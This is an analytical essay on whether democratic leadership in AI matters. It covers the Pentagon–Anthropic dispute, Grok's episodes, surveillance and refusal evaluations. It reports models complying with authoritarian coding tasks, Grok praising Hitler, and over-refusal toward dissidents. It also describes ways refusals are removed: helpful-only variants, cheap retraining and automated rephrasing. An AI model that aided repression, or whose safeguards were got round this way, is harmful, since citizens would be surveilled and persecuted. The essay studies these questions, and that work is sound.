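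The Department's general terms are clearer. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, and in February he told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns. If officials follow his order, every developer that signs a new contract gives up the right to forbid a lawful use. Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google disagreed and signed a brief, in their personal capacities, supporting Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, according to the docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

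### When developers change a model's politics themselves

Companies can give a model a political slant without a government order. In his order, Trump complains that one model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures because its developer had trained it to put diversity ahead of accuracy. The order doesn't name the model, but the description fits Google's Gemini. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people in February 2024, after users mocked the results.

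Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has had several such episodes. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and started publishing its prompts. In July the company instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on the social network X. xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction and apologised.

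Editing a system prompt is a quick way to change a model's politics because it requires no retraining. One person can rewrite the prompt in an afternoon, and millions of users get different answers that evening. The change is also easy to reverse and affects only the company's own service. Changes made in post-training last longer and are harder for outsiders to notice. The nationalist lean that Buyl and colleagues found in Grok in late 2024 predates both episodes.

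The US government did not use its buying power against xAI after Grok's posts about Hitler. On July 14, 2025, less than a week after the posts, the Pentagon announced an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same maximum as Anthropic's. Trump signed the neutrality order nine days later, and none of its examples of bias resembles Grok's posts. Officials can therefore apply a neutral-sounding rule to one side's errors and overlook the other's, which is easier when the rule has no objective test.

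### Comparison with China

The table compares the three American cases with the Chinese rules on AI services for the public.

| | Neutrality order | Measures against Anthropic | xAI's changes to Grok | Chinese rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchasing condition or general law | Purchasing condition | Purchasing decision, plus an attempted ban on dealings with contractors | Neither | General law |
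| Public or secret | Public, but vague | Private threats, later public | Prompts public since May 2025, training mostly secret | Public and detailed, but companies' keyword lists are not |
| Court challenge | Available | Two lawsuits with opposite results | Little that a user could sue over | No independent court |
| Rival models | Many | Many, but the Department wants the same terms from all | Many | Many, all subject to the same rules |

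China's published rules for AI models are in some respects clearer than America's. A Chinese developer can look up how many test questions its model must refuse and what percentage it must get right. An American developer has no such figure for "ideological neutrality", and Anthropic could not have learned from any published rule that insisting on a contract term would get it labeled a supply chain risk. But Americans found out how their government had behaved because a court made it produce its memo and emails. Chinese companies can sue government agencies over some decisions, but the judges answer to the Communist Party.

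Rival models also give users a wider choice of political views in the United States than in China. An American who dislikes Grok's politics can switch to Claude, Gemini or a Chinese model. A person in Shanghai can choose from many chatbots too, but every provider has had to prepare its model for the same official tests, and the Great Firewall blocks most foreign models.

These cases all come from the United States, the democracy whose V-Dem score fell furthest in 2025. Constantin (2026) argues in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the fight could not have taken this form in Europe. The American cases are therefore better evidence of what a democratic government can try to do than of what democracies usually do.

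### Whether the differences are decisive

People who think the differences are decisive can point to Anthropic, which refused the government in public, sued, won an order against the president's ban within a month, and went on selling its models. Rivals' employees, retired military officers and 149 former judges filed briefs on its side. It is hard to imagine Alibaba or DeepSeek refusing a demand from the Chinese military, publishing the reasons and then winning in court. An American law that required every chatbot to uphold official values, as China's Interim Measures do, would also face an immediate challenge under the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

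The opposing view is that a government doesn't need such a law if it can make refusal expensive enough. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that the full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and billions of dollars in 2026. Most companies would give in sooner, and one that gives in during private negotiations leaves no court record. The pressure can also continue after a legal victory. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* quoted lawyers who advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, which is more than the ruling requires. Even Anthropic began to write more carefully. Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026) took the company's conciliatory tone in early March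 as a sign that the threats were working.

Each side is right about a different use of AI. The American government has so far had little visible effect on what chatbots tell the public about politics, while China's rules have a large effect. A company can refuse federal contracts and still sell to everyone else, and users who dislike its model can leave. Threats work much better when the government is the customer. Even Lin, who ruled against the Department on almost every point, wrote that it was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Even if Anthropic won every remaining appeal, the Department could still buy a model from a company that sets no limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons, and only the law would restrain how it used that model.

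## Whether a model's values matter when the state decides how it is used

A common objection to the argument for democratic leadership in AI is that a model is a tool and does what its owner wants. If so, a model's obedience matters much more than the political opinions in its answers, and what a state does with AI depends on who gives the orders and who can stop them. A thought experiment helps show how much of this objection is right.

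### Two models and two users

Suppose an agency holds a million private messages and wants a list of everyone who plans to demonstrate on Saturday, with the organisers at the top. It can use either of two language models. One sounds liberal, describing the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests accurately and writing warmly about freedom of assembly. The other is censored and won't discuss the protests. Otherwise, the models are equally capable and do whatever the user asks. A secret police force tries each model, and so does an agency that needs a judge's warrant to read the messages and has to defend its evidence in court.

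| | Secret police | Agency answerable to courts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal-sounding model | Police get the list and arrest the organisers | No list without a warrant; anyone charged can challenge the evidence |
| Censored model | Police get the list and arrest the organisers | No list without a warrant; anyone charged can challenge the evidence |

For the demonstrators, the choice of model makes no difference and the choice of user makes nearly all of it.

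The model does matter when people rely on what it writes. Suppose the accountable agency also decides asylum claims, and an official asks for a summary of how China treats Uyghurs. A censored model might describe a detention camp as a vocational training centre, and the official might then send an asylum seeker back to detention. A court could correct the mistake only if somebody noticed it.

Censorship can also make a model less useful to the secret police. Liu and colleagues asked four Chinese models to label requests instead of carrying them out, and Doubao refused 84.7% of the time when the request was about political organising in China. But Qwen3.8 Max agreed with the researchers on every item they compared. So models that usually refuse to help a citizen organise a petition in China can still identify requests that involve organising people, which is much of what a police force would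 want. However, the researchers framed this as a harmless labelling task and used invented requests.

The thought experiment assumes that both models obey, which seems close to the truth for most models. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark, measured authoritarian leanings in models from the United States, the European Union, Russia and China, and found that a model's origin didn't predict how strong they were. A simple authoritarian instruction from the operator, the party that runs the service, greatly increased those leanings in 15 of the 17 models.

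### Why rulers have needed people

Rulers have had trouble getting people to obey them. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time employees and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million. Somebody had to listen to each tapped telephone, write up the conversation and decide whether it mattered. Each of those people cost money and could get bored, take a bribe or warn a friend.

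Soldiers and police matter even more. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded much more often when members of the security forces changed sides. This may be partly because soldiers are more willing to desert a government that already looks finished. But Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the capital the same day the Romanian army changed sides in December 1989, and it is hard to see how he could have lost power so quickly if the army had kept shooting.

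One person's refusal often achieves nothing. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Army into Beijing against the protesters. The authorities imprisoned him, other officers took over, and the army went in. Human refusal checks a ruler's power when many people refuse at once, or when the ruler fears they might.

Amodei and Aschenbrenner expect AI to remove this check. Language models can already do much of the work of the listeners and clerks, so the state needs fewer people and can choose them for loyalty. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI supports authoritarian practices, describes a dramatic fall in the labour that mass surveillance requires. Replacing soldiers and riot police would require machines that can control a crowd, and no government has yet shown that it can do this without people.

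Copies of a model also behave alike. Ten thousand soldiers each decide whether to fire, though each may be influenced by what the others do, while ten thousand drones running the same software would respond to the same order in much the same way. They might all refuse if the developer had trained the software to do so, but someone could retrain it to obey, and then they might all fire.

The ruler would still need engineers, technicians and guards for the data centres, and some of them could sabotage the system or leak its secrets. But they would be far fewer than the soldiers in an army, and the ruler could pay them well and watch them closely.

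### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best statistical evidence that AI helps an autocracy control its people concerns facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether Chinese local governments buy more of it after unrest, and whether it works. The study combined data on 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. The unrest data came from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. Purchases of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras rose after unrest in the same area.

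It is harder to tell whether the purchases prevented later protests, because the places that bought the most also had the most unrest. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but is outside local officials' control, as MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges* explains. In areas that had already bought a lot of facial recognition, weather that favoured protests led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. This evidence is indirect, but it addresses the most obvious objection, that calm and troubled places buy different amounts.

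The government's contracts also helped the companies that won them, which went on to develop more software, including products for commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues call this an "AI-tocracy", in which spending on repression funds innovation that makes repression more effective. In this industry, at least, political control seems to have created a market, although many people expect autocracies to fall behind because they stifle new ideas.

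The study doesn't show that machines have replaced human enforcers, since police officers still have to arrest the protesters that cameras identify. Its protest data come from news reports in a country that censors the news, so many small protests are probably missing. The data also end before governments could use modern language models, which can both read messages and recognise faces.

More recent accounts mostly describe what the Chinese state has deployed and don't measure the effects. In its 2028 paper, Anthropic describes security agencies in Xinjiang combining facial recognition with biometric data and intercepted communications, on a scale that people alone couldn't manage. It also says the Chinese military is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support hacking. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but other researchers can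 check its claims about what the state buys against procurement records.

Automated censorship gives the state broader control, but it also leaves officials knowing less about their own country. Liu and colleagues point out that when a chatbot refuses to help citizens criticise the government, officials lose what they could have learned from the criticism.

### Surveillance by democracies

Democratic governments buy many of the same tools. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency had been secretly collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled the programme unlawful, and Congress ended it. Both acted only after Snowden broke the rules to tell the public, and an AI system doing his job might never have told anyone.

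Courts have also restrained facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully on passing crowds, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force rewrote its policy and later resumed using the cameras. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a theft he hadn't committed, after software wrongly matched his face with a suspect's. He sued, and in a 2024 settlement the police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a match alone.

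A Chinese protester identified by the same kind of software couldn't expect either result. But in both cases people could find out about the surveillance, and courts are much less useful to someone who never learns that an AI has read their messages.

### The strike on a school in Minab

Foreigners have even less protection. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran.

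How much AI was to blame is still disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence of a fault in its software (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one (The Next Web, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

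If old intelligence was the cause, the model's political opinions were irrelevant, because a model whose answers strongly support human rights can still pass on a wrong database entry. Speed may have mattered more. A thousand targets in a day is about 42 an hour, and having a human approve each strike is a weak safeguard if there is no time to check whether the file on the building is still accurate.

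Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects more broadly to Amodei's preference for democracies. It argues that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country, so the rest of the world should care more about which countries attack others. It considers the United States much worse than China by that standard, citing Vietnam, the wars after September 11, 2001, and the recent abduction of Venezuela's president.

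This is a serious problem for anyone who expects a state to show restraint abroad because it holds elections at home. The people of Minab can't punish an American president for a war the way American voters can. The comparison with China is less certain, because China's record comes from decades when it was militarily weaker than the United States. We don't know how its government would behave with a large military lead in AI.

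### Models that refuse

If AI replaces the soldiers and clerks who might have refused an order, perhaps developers can train the AI to refuse instead. In March 2026, the political scientist Andrew Hall tested whether current models would refuse. For *The Dictatorship Eval*, he gave five models 138 scenarios in which a government or company wanted help with tasks such as mass surveillance, disinformation, or finding and targeting its critics. The scenarios had six levels of difficulty, from open requests to programming tasks that looked innocent. Other AI models scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as resistance.

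Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half of the direct requests and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. Grok, for instance, designed a court reform that would end judicial independence while appearing to modernise the judiciary. When the request developed over several turns, Claude and GPT-5.4 still resisted every time, while DeepSeek always complied.

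Most of these differences disappeared in programming tasks. Hall asked the models to make small changes to software whose code made its authoritarian purpose clear, and all five complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. Claude added logging to a system that gave a company's critics worse answers. Claude refused once, when the code was meant to identify political dissidents and disrupt their activities.

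A repressive state may need little more from a model than help with ordinary engineering jobs. A ministry can divide a system for crushing dissent into such jobs without disclosing its purpose, as it would with human programmers who might object to the whole system.

Newer models do better overall. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* copied the test's public leaderboard on July 20, 2026, when it covered 20 models and 103 scenarios that Hall had kept back. The table gives the totals for nine of the models.

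| Model | Developer's country | Scenarios resisted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | United States | 91.3% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | 85.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | United States | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 53.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 46.6% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | China | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 11.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 0.0% |

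These figures are second-hand, and Live in the Future contradicts itself about the individual levels. It reports that Llama resisted every direct request, but also that Llama resisted nothing. If the totals are right, the developer's country is a poor predictor of whether a model will help a would-be dictator. Kimi K3 mostly refused to write posts criticising China when Quelle and colleagues asked, yet it resisted helping a would-be dictator almost as much as the best American model did.

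A larger study, *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026), had a similar result. It tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models with requests for help gaining power. On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power without taking it from anyone, and 23.6% of requests to take it from someone else. The refusal rate for taking power rose from 13.8% when the loser was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society. The study detected no effect of the developer's country on refusal rates, although the Chinese models refused somewhat more often and the difference was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.067).

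Even so, the models helped with more than half of the requests to take power from a society. Each request was a single message that named no particular method, which made it less objectionable than a detailed plan for rigging an election. Models that refused to help with power grabs more often also tended to refuse unrelated awkward requests more often, so a high score may partly reflect general caution.

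A model's general caution can help the authorities. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models routinely refuse to help people get around rules, even when the rules are deeply unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (Oversight Board, 2026) tested ten commercial models and found them more than twice as likely to refuse to write criticism of repressive governments as of freer ones. A model with both faults would refuse to help a dissident avoid a censor but would still fix a bug in the censor's software.

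### Who can undo a refusal

Developers can leave out the training that makes a model refuse requests. The system card (the published safety report) for Claude Opus 4.8 mentions a "helpful-only" variant of an earlier Claude model, made without this training, which Anthropic used to simulate people trying to misuse the new model. A government that could make a company hand over such a variant wouldn't need to get past the public version's refusals.

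A state with its own copy of an open-weight model can remove the model's refusals without the developer's help. A Chinese ministry that wanted an obedient model could start from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refuses little, or retrain Kimi K3. An American agency could retrain Llama in the same way.

Officials who can't change a model's weights can try rewording the request. Liu and colleagues used an automated search to rephrase requests that Chinese models had refused in English, with up to 64 attempts for each, and got help in 74.5% of cases. These results are preliminary. The search worked much less often on Claude and Gemini, but an official whose model keeps refusing can also switch to another supplier.

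Democratic governments can also put pressure on developers. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that in 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 at the end of June. Restricting who can use a model is very different from ordering a company to train one to obey, but a company that needs the government's permission to sell its best model has a strong reason to listen when officials complain about refusals.

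Hall accepts most of this. In his newsletter, Free Systems, he writes that the head of a leading laboratory or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's guardrails, so limits on such people have to come from outside the model. He also announced that Anthropic was using his test to train and evaluate Claude. The system card supports only the claim about evaluation. It includes a measure inspired by Hall's test, "Undermining liberal democracy", and states that the evaluations don't reuse the prompts or detailed scenarios from training.

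Refusals could still be useful against people with less power. A police chief who rents a model over the internet can't retrain it, and neither can a mid-level official acting without approval. Retraining also takes time, skilled people and a deliberate decision, so it leaves evidence that a court or journalist might find. The need to retrain could matter a great deal in a country with working courts, but it would probably only delay a state that controls the courts, the press and the model's weights.

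### Refusing an elected government

Even if such refusals could last, it isn't obvious that a democracy should want them. Hall himself raises the objection that a private company shouldn't overrule an elected government, much as Hegseth did against Anthropic's limits. The model also often lacks the context to judge a request well. A request to "optimize citizen engagement scoring" could come from a city that wants more people at public meetings or from one that wants to punish people who don't attend.

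Supporters of refusal can answer that democracies already expect some disobedience. Soldiers in the United States and Germany must refuse plainly criminal orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners, and few people think this puts them above the elected government. A model could similarly refuse to search private messages until a judge issued a warrant. The legislature would then set the limits, and the company would only build them into the model.

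A rule of refusing only unlawful orders works only where the law is reasonably good. An autocracy can make repression legal, and a model that followed the rule would then help carry it out. To protect people there, the model would have to refuse repressive orders even when they are lawful, so someone other than the government would have to decide what counts as repressive. In a democracy, training a model to refuse lawful orders in this way would let its developer block policies that voters had chosen.

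As a compromise, Hall thinks models should at least be able to recognise what kind of system they are helping to build. His programming tasks suggest that they mostly can't or don't. Laws, contracts and courts would then determine whether a model should, for example, refuse, warn the programmer or report the matter to an inspector. If the inspector is independent of the secret police, reporting would restore something like the clerk who warns a friend.

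## Whether a lead in AI lets a state shape other countries

How a state uses AI at home matters most to its own citizens. Which state leads matters to people elsewhere only if the lead gives that state power over their countries or if its technology and rules spread to them. Both depend on how large the lead is and what the state leads in.

### How far ahead the United States is

The lead in model capability is about three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model's benchmark score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so companies can download a better model from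 China than from the United States.

These figures are approximate. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the gap grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true American lead could be longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026.

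The gap in hacking ability is wider. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Lee and Barry (2026) found that the best open-weight model on their index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a gap of four to seven months. Its later tests, described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026), suggest that this gap has stayed about the same. Kimi matched an Anthropic model from June at breaking into simulated company networks and didn't refuse any of the tasks.

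The United States has a very large lead in computing power. The table combines estimates from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) with company spending plans from Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, by location | 72% | About 10% |
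| Share owned at the end of 2025 | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% (all companies) |
| Computing power of AI chips produced in 2026 | Nvidia: 100 | Huawei: less than 4 |
| Planned investment | $650 billion in 2026 (four companies) | $53 billion over three years (Alibaba) |

The ownership figures leave out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power, though the range is very wide.

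The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, yet its models are only a few months ahead. Anthropic blames distillation, but another reason is that companies also need chips to serve their customers. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it launched Kimi K3 in July because it had run out of computing capacity. A government would face the same shortage. Every genius in Amodei's imagined data centre needs chips, so with an equally good model and a seventh of the computing power, China could run only about a seventh as many copies. The three-month gap between models therefore understates the American advantage.

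### What the lead is worth

Amodei returned to the military argument in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world because projects linked to the Communist Party could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*).

Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei leaves out most of the steps between a better model and military domination, such as finding the minerals, building the drones, training the crews and moving everything to the battlefield. He also wants to know whether the other side could defend itself and how long the advantage would last. His example of a lead that would matter is the ability to hack American weapons and infrastructure in ways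 that American systems could neither detect nor repair.

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official under President Biden, and Jim Mitre made a similar case in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. In their summary of the article, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, they count at least five races between the two countries. These include innovation, bringing AI into the armed forces, bringing it into the economy, and shaping the technology that the rest of the world uses. A country could build the best model and still lose several of these races.

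The two governments seem to disagree about this too. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), the United States is betting that the best models will bring a strategic advantage, while China is betting on wide adoption, cheap models and AI in factories and machines. In the judgment of the bank's analysts, the United States is ahead overall, but its lead is fragile and China is gaining in the areas where gains are hardest to reverse. China also has much more energy available for data centres. According to Stanford HAI, one company in Taiwan makes almost all the leading AI chips, so a war over Taiwan could damage the American lead, although Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a chip supply shock as the United States.

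How much a lead matters depends on how fast AI improves. If progress stays near its present pace, a state three months behind will usually have the same capability before the leader has built many weapons with it. If AI starts to do decades of research in a few years, as Aschenbrenner expects in Situational Awareness, the leader could design several generations of weapons in three months. Factories would still take time to build, though the leader's AI might speed this up by designing them.

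Hacking offers a small real test of whether a lead in AI lets a state shape other countries. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release. By September, an American developer had found that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. For roughly five months, Americans had a capability that China apparently lacked. This gave defenders valuable time to find and repair flaws in their software, but there is no public sign that it let the United States dictate anything to China.

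### Exports of surveillance equipment

A state can also shape other countries by selling them AI products. Facial recognition is the clearest case, and China sells more of it than any other country. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja et al., 2023) covers 1,636 international deals for AI products, with buyers in 136 countries. Chinese companies made 201 of the deals for facial recognition, and American companies made 128.

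A study by economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest at home. It found no such pattern in purchases of American AI or of other advanced Chinese technology. Low prices and Chinese loans are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, since they should affect other products too.

Political institutions in the buying countries also tended to get worse around the same time. This doesn't show that the cameras were the cause, because a government planning a crackdown has good reason to buy cameras first. In that case China would have exported tools of repression to rulers who already wanted them, without changing anyone's values.

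In 2019 Steven Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, found AI surveillance in 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. Advanced democracies were more likely to use the technology than closed autocracies (51% against 37%), partly no doubt because they could afford it. Feldstein's 2022 update found AI surveillance in 97 of 179 countries. His index counts a single trial the same as a national network and doesn't distinguish lawful policing from abuse.

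Companies in democracies also sell to repressive governments. Feldstein and Brian Kot found in 2023 that at least 74 governments had bought commercial spyware or tools for extracting data from phones since 2011, and that 44 of them were autocracies. Firms based in Israel or connected to it had supplied 56 of the 74. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that a French company had sold facial recognition equipment to the police in Shanghai. Democratic leadership in this market would leave repressive governments with fewer suppliers only if democracies refused to sell to them. Democracies do sometimes refuse, and the US government put the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group on a trade blacklist in 2021.

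### Chinese models abroad

Open-weight models have spread Chinese AI much further, including in the United States. In November 2026 the Republican-chaired House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) published a joint investigation, for which they had collected documents from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that American firms from startups to Fortune 500 companies were adopting Chinese models because the models were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

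Airbnb uses adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support. One assistant handles about 80,000 conversations a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). But Airbnb has not paid Alibaba or any other Chinese developer, and because it runs the assistant on servers in the United States, Beijing has no obvious way to read guests' messages.

The chairmen nevertheless fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through rural American telephone networks until Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. They point out that companies adapt and rename models and build them into other products, which makes them harder to trace than radio equipment. In another respect a model is much less of a threat, because a downloaded model keeps working whatever the Chinese government decides, whereas a telephone network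 needs spare parts and updates from its supplier.

Beijing could control access to the next model. The committees report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. A company that had built its products around Kimi would then have to pay, keep using an ageing model, or switch to a rival. Switching can take months, but it is possible as long as good rivals exist. This is one reason the committees recommend building American open-weight models. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

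The committees believe China is deliberately trying to make other countries dependent on it. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* describes an $8 billion national investment fund in 2025 and a $295 billion plan for AI infrastructure in 2026. But a company like Moonshot also has a commercial reason to give its weights away, because it lacks the chips to serve everyone and other companies can run the model for it.

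Giving away a model also gives power to people no government chose. South Korean banks suffered a series of break-ins in autumn 2026. According to public reports cited by the committees, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. If so, the model helped the attacker, but not necessarily China.

### Removing the restrictions

In an April letter to Airbnb, two House committees warned that Chinese models censor and manipulate information. A downloaded copy of a model doesn't include the developer's filters, but it does keep the effects of training, so how much it censors or manipulates information depends largely on how the new owner modifies it.

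Further training can remove at least some of the censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1. Perplexity had identified about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors, gathered some 40,000 questions about them and trained the model to answer. It reported that in its own tests the new version discussed these subjects freely and reasoned as well as the original. The House committees estimate that removing a model's safeguards against misuse costs a few thousand dollars in computing power.

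Most companies have no reason to look for censorship in the Chinese models they use. Few people ask a holiday rental company's assistant about Tiananmen Square, so Airbnb could train Qwen on support cases for years without finding out whether it still censored the topic. Censorship would matter in a history tutor or a news summariser, but the people who build those products may not think to test for it. Chinese models are therefore likely to have the most political influence abroad where a small company or school system uses one nearly unchanged to tell people about the world.

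### Rules and institutions

A leading state could spread its rules through sales, training or treaties. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program, which supports groups of companies that sell chips, models, security and applications abroad as a package. The companies must comply with existing export controls, but the order doesn't otherwise require buyers to protect free speech or limit surveillance, so it may spread American technology without American legal protections.

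Both governments also train people. *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions* (Mbachu, 2026) describes American-sponsored classes in Burkina Faso, which has had a military government since 2022. It also describes a Chinese college where students from Indonesia and Laos learn about industrial automation and the Chinese view of AI.

China bases its case on equality between states. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 says that every country, whatever its size or political system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. It calls for respect for national sovereignty and opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' affairs or forming exclusive groups to hold others back. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI, with American support and more than 140 sponsors. In July 2025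 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai, and a year later Xi appealed for inclusive cooperation at the city's annual AI conference.

Beijing also presents China as the country under threat. In an article translated in *Why China Will Rule AI* (Gardels, 2026), Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, accuses hostile forces of using AI to wage a "cognitive war" against China and calls American hacking models a danger to its infrastructure.

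The Chinese position appeals to governments that can't buy the chips they want. China has also published the weights of its best models, which most American companies have not done. But the sovereignty China defends belongs to governments. A rule against foreign interference doesn't protect a Laotian journalist whose government uses AI to read her messages, and it may leave her less protected if it discourages other countries from objecting.

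Democracies have written a treaty that addresses people's rights. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires its parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Japan, Mexico, Uruguay and other countries outside Europe helped negotiate it, and the United States signed it under President Biden. However, it excludes national defence, lets states exempt national security, and leaves each state some choice about how to cover private companies. It is therefore weakest on armies and intelligence agencies, where proponents of democratic leadership see the greatest danger.

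A country's rules can spread even if it doesn't lead in AI. The European Union builds few frontier models, yet foreign companies have to follow its AI Act to sell there. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, resembles the Act in putting stricter duties on systems that could do serious harm. A large market seems to matter at least as much as good models for spreading rules. China may find its system hard to export. Bequelin (2026) argues in *Shooting the Suns* that it depends on an unusually capable bureaucracy with a very long history, which other countries can't easily copy.

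### Who would belong to the coalition

Amodei wants democracies to share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries, but the United States is already allowing chip exports to Gulf monarchies, which makes it unclear which countries would count as democracies. In May 2025, during a visit by Trump, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The state-linked company G42 is building it, and OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia are among the partners in the first phase. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. In November the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

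The UAE is a monarchy that scores barely higher than China on V-Dem's liberal index. G42's chairman is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. The UAE has held the human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor in prison since 2017. The year before his arrest, someone tried to break into his phone with NSO Group spyware, and the researchers who examined it suspected the Emirati government.

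Defenders of the projects argue that Gulf rulers have the money and energy to build data centres whatever Washington does, and that if American companies don't supply them, Chinese ones will. Supplying them also gives the United States some control, because it can attach conditions and refuse to send replacement chips. G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. These conditions protect American technology from China but do little to protect Emirati citizens from their own government.

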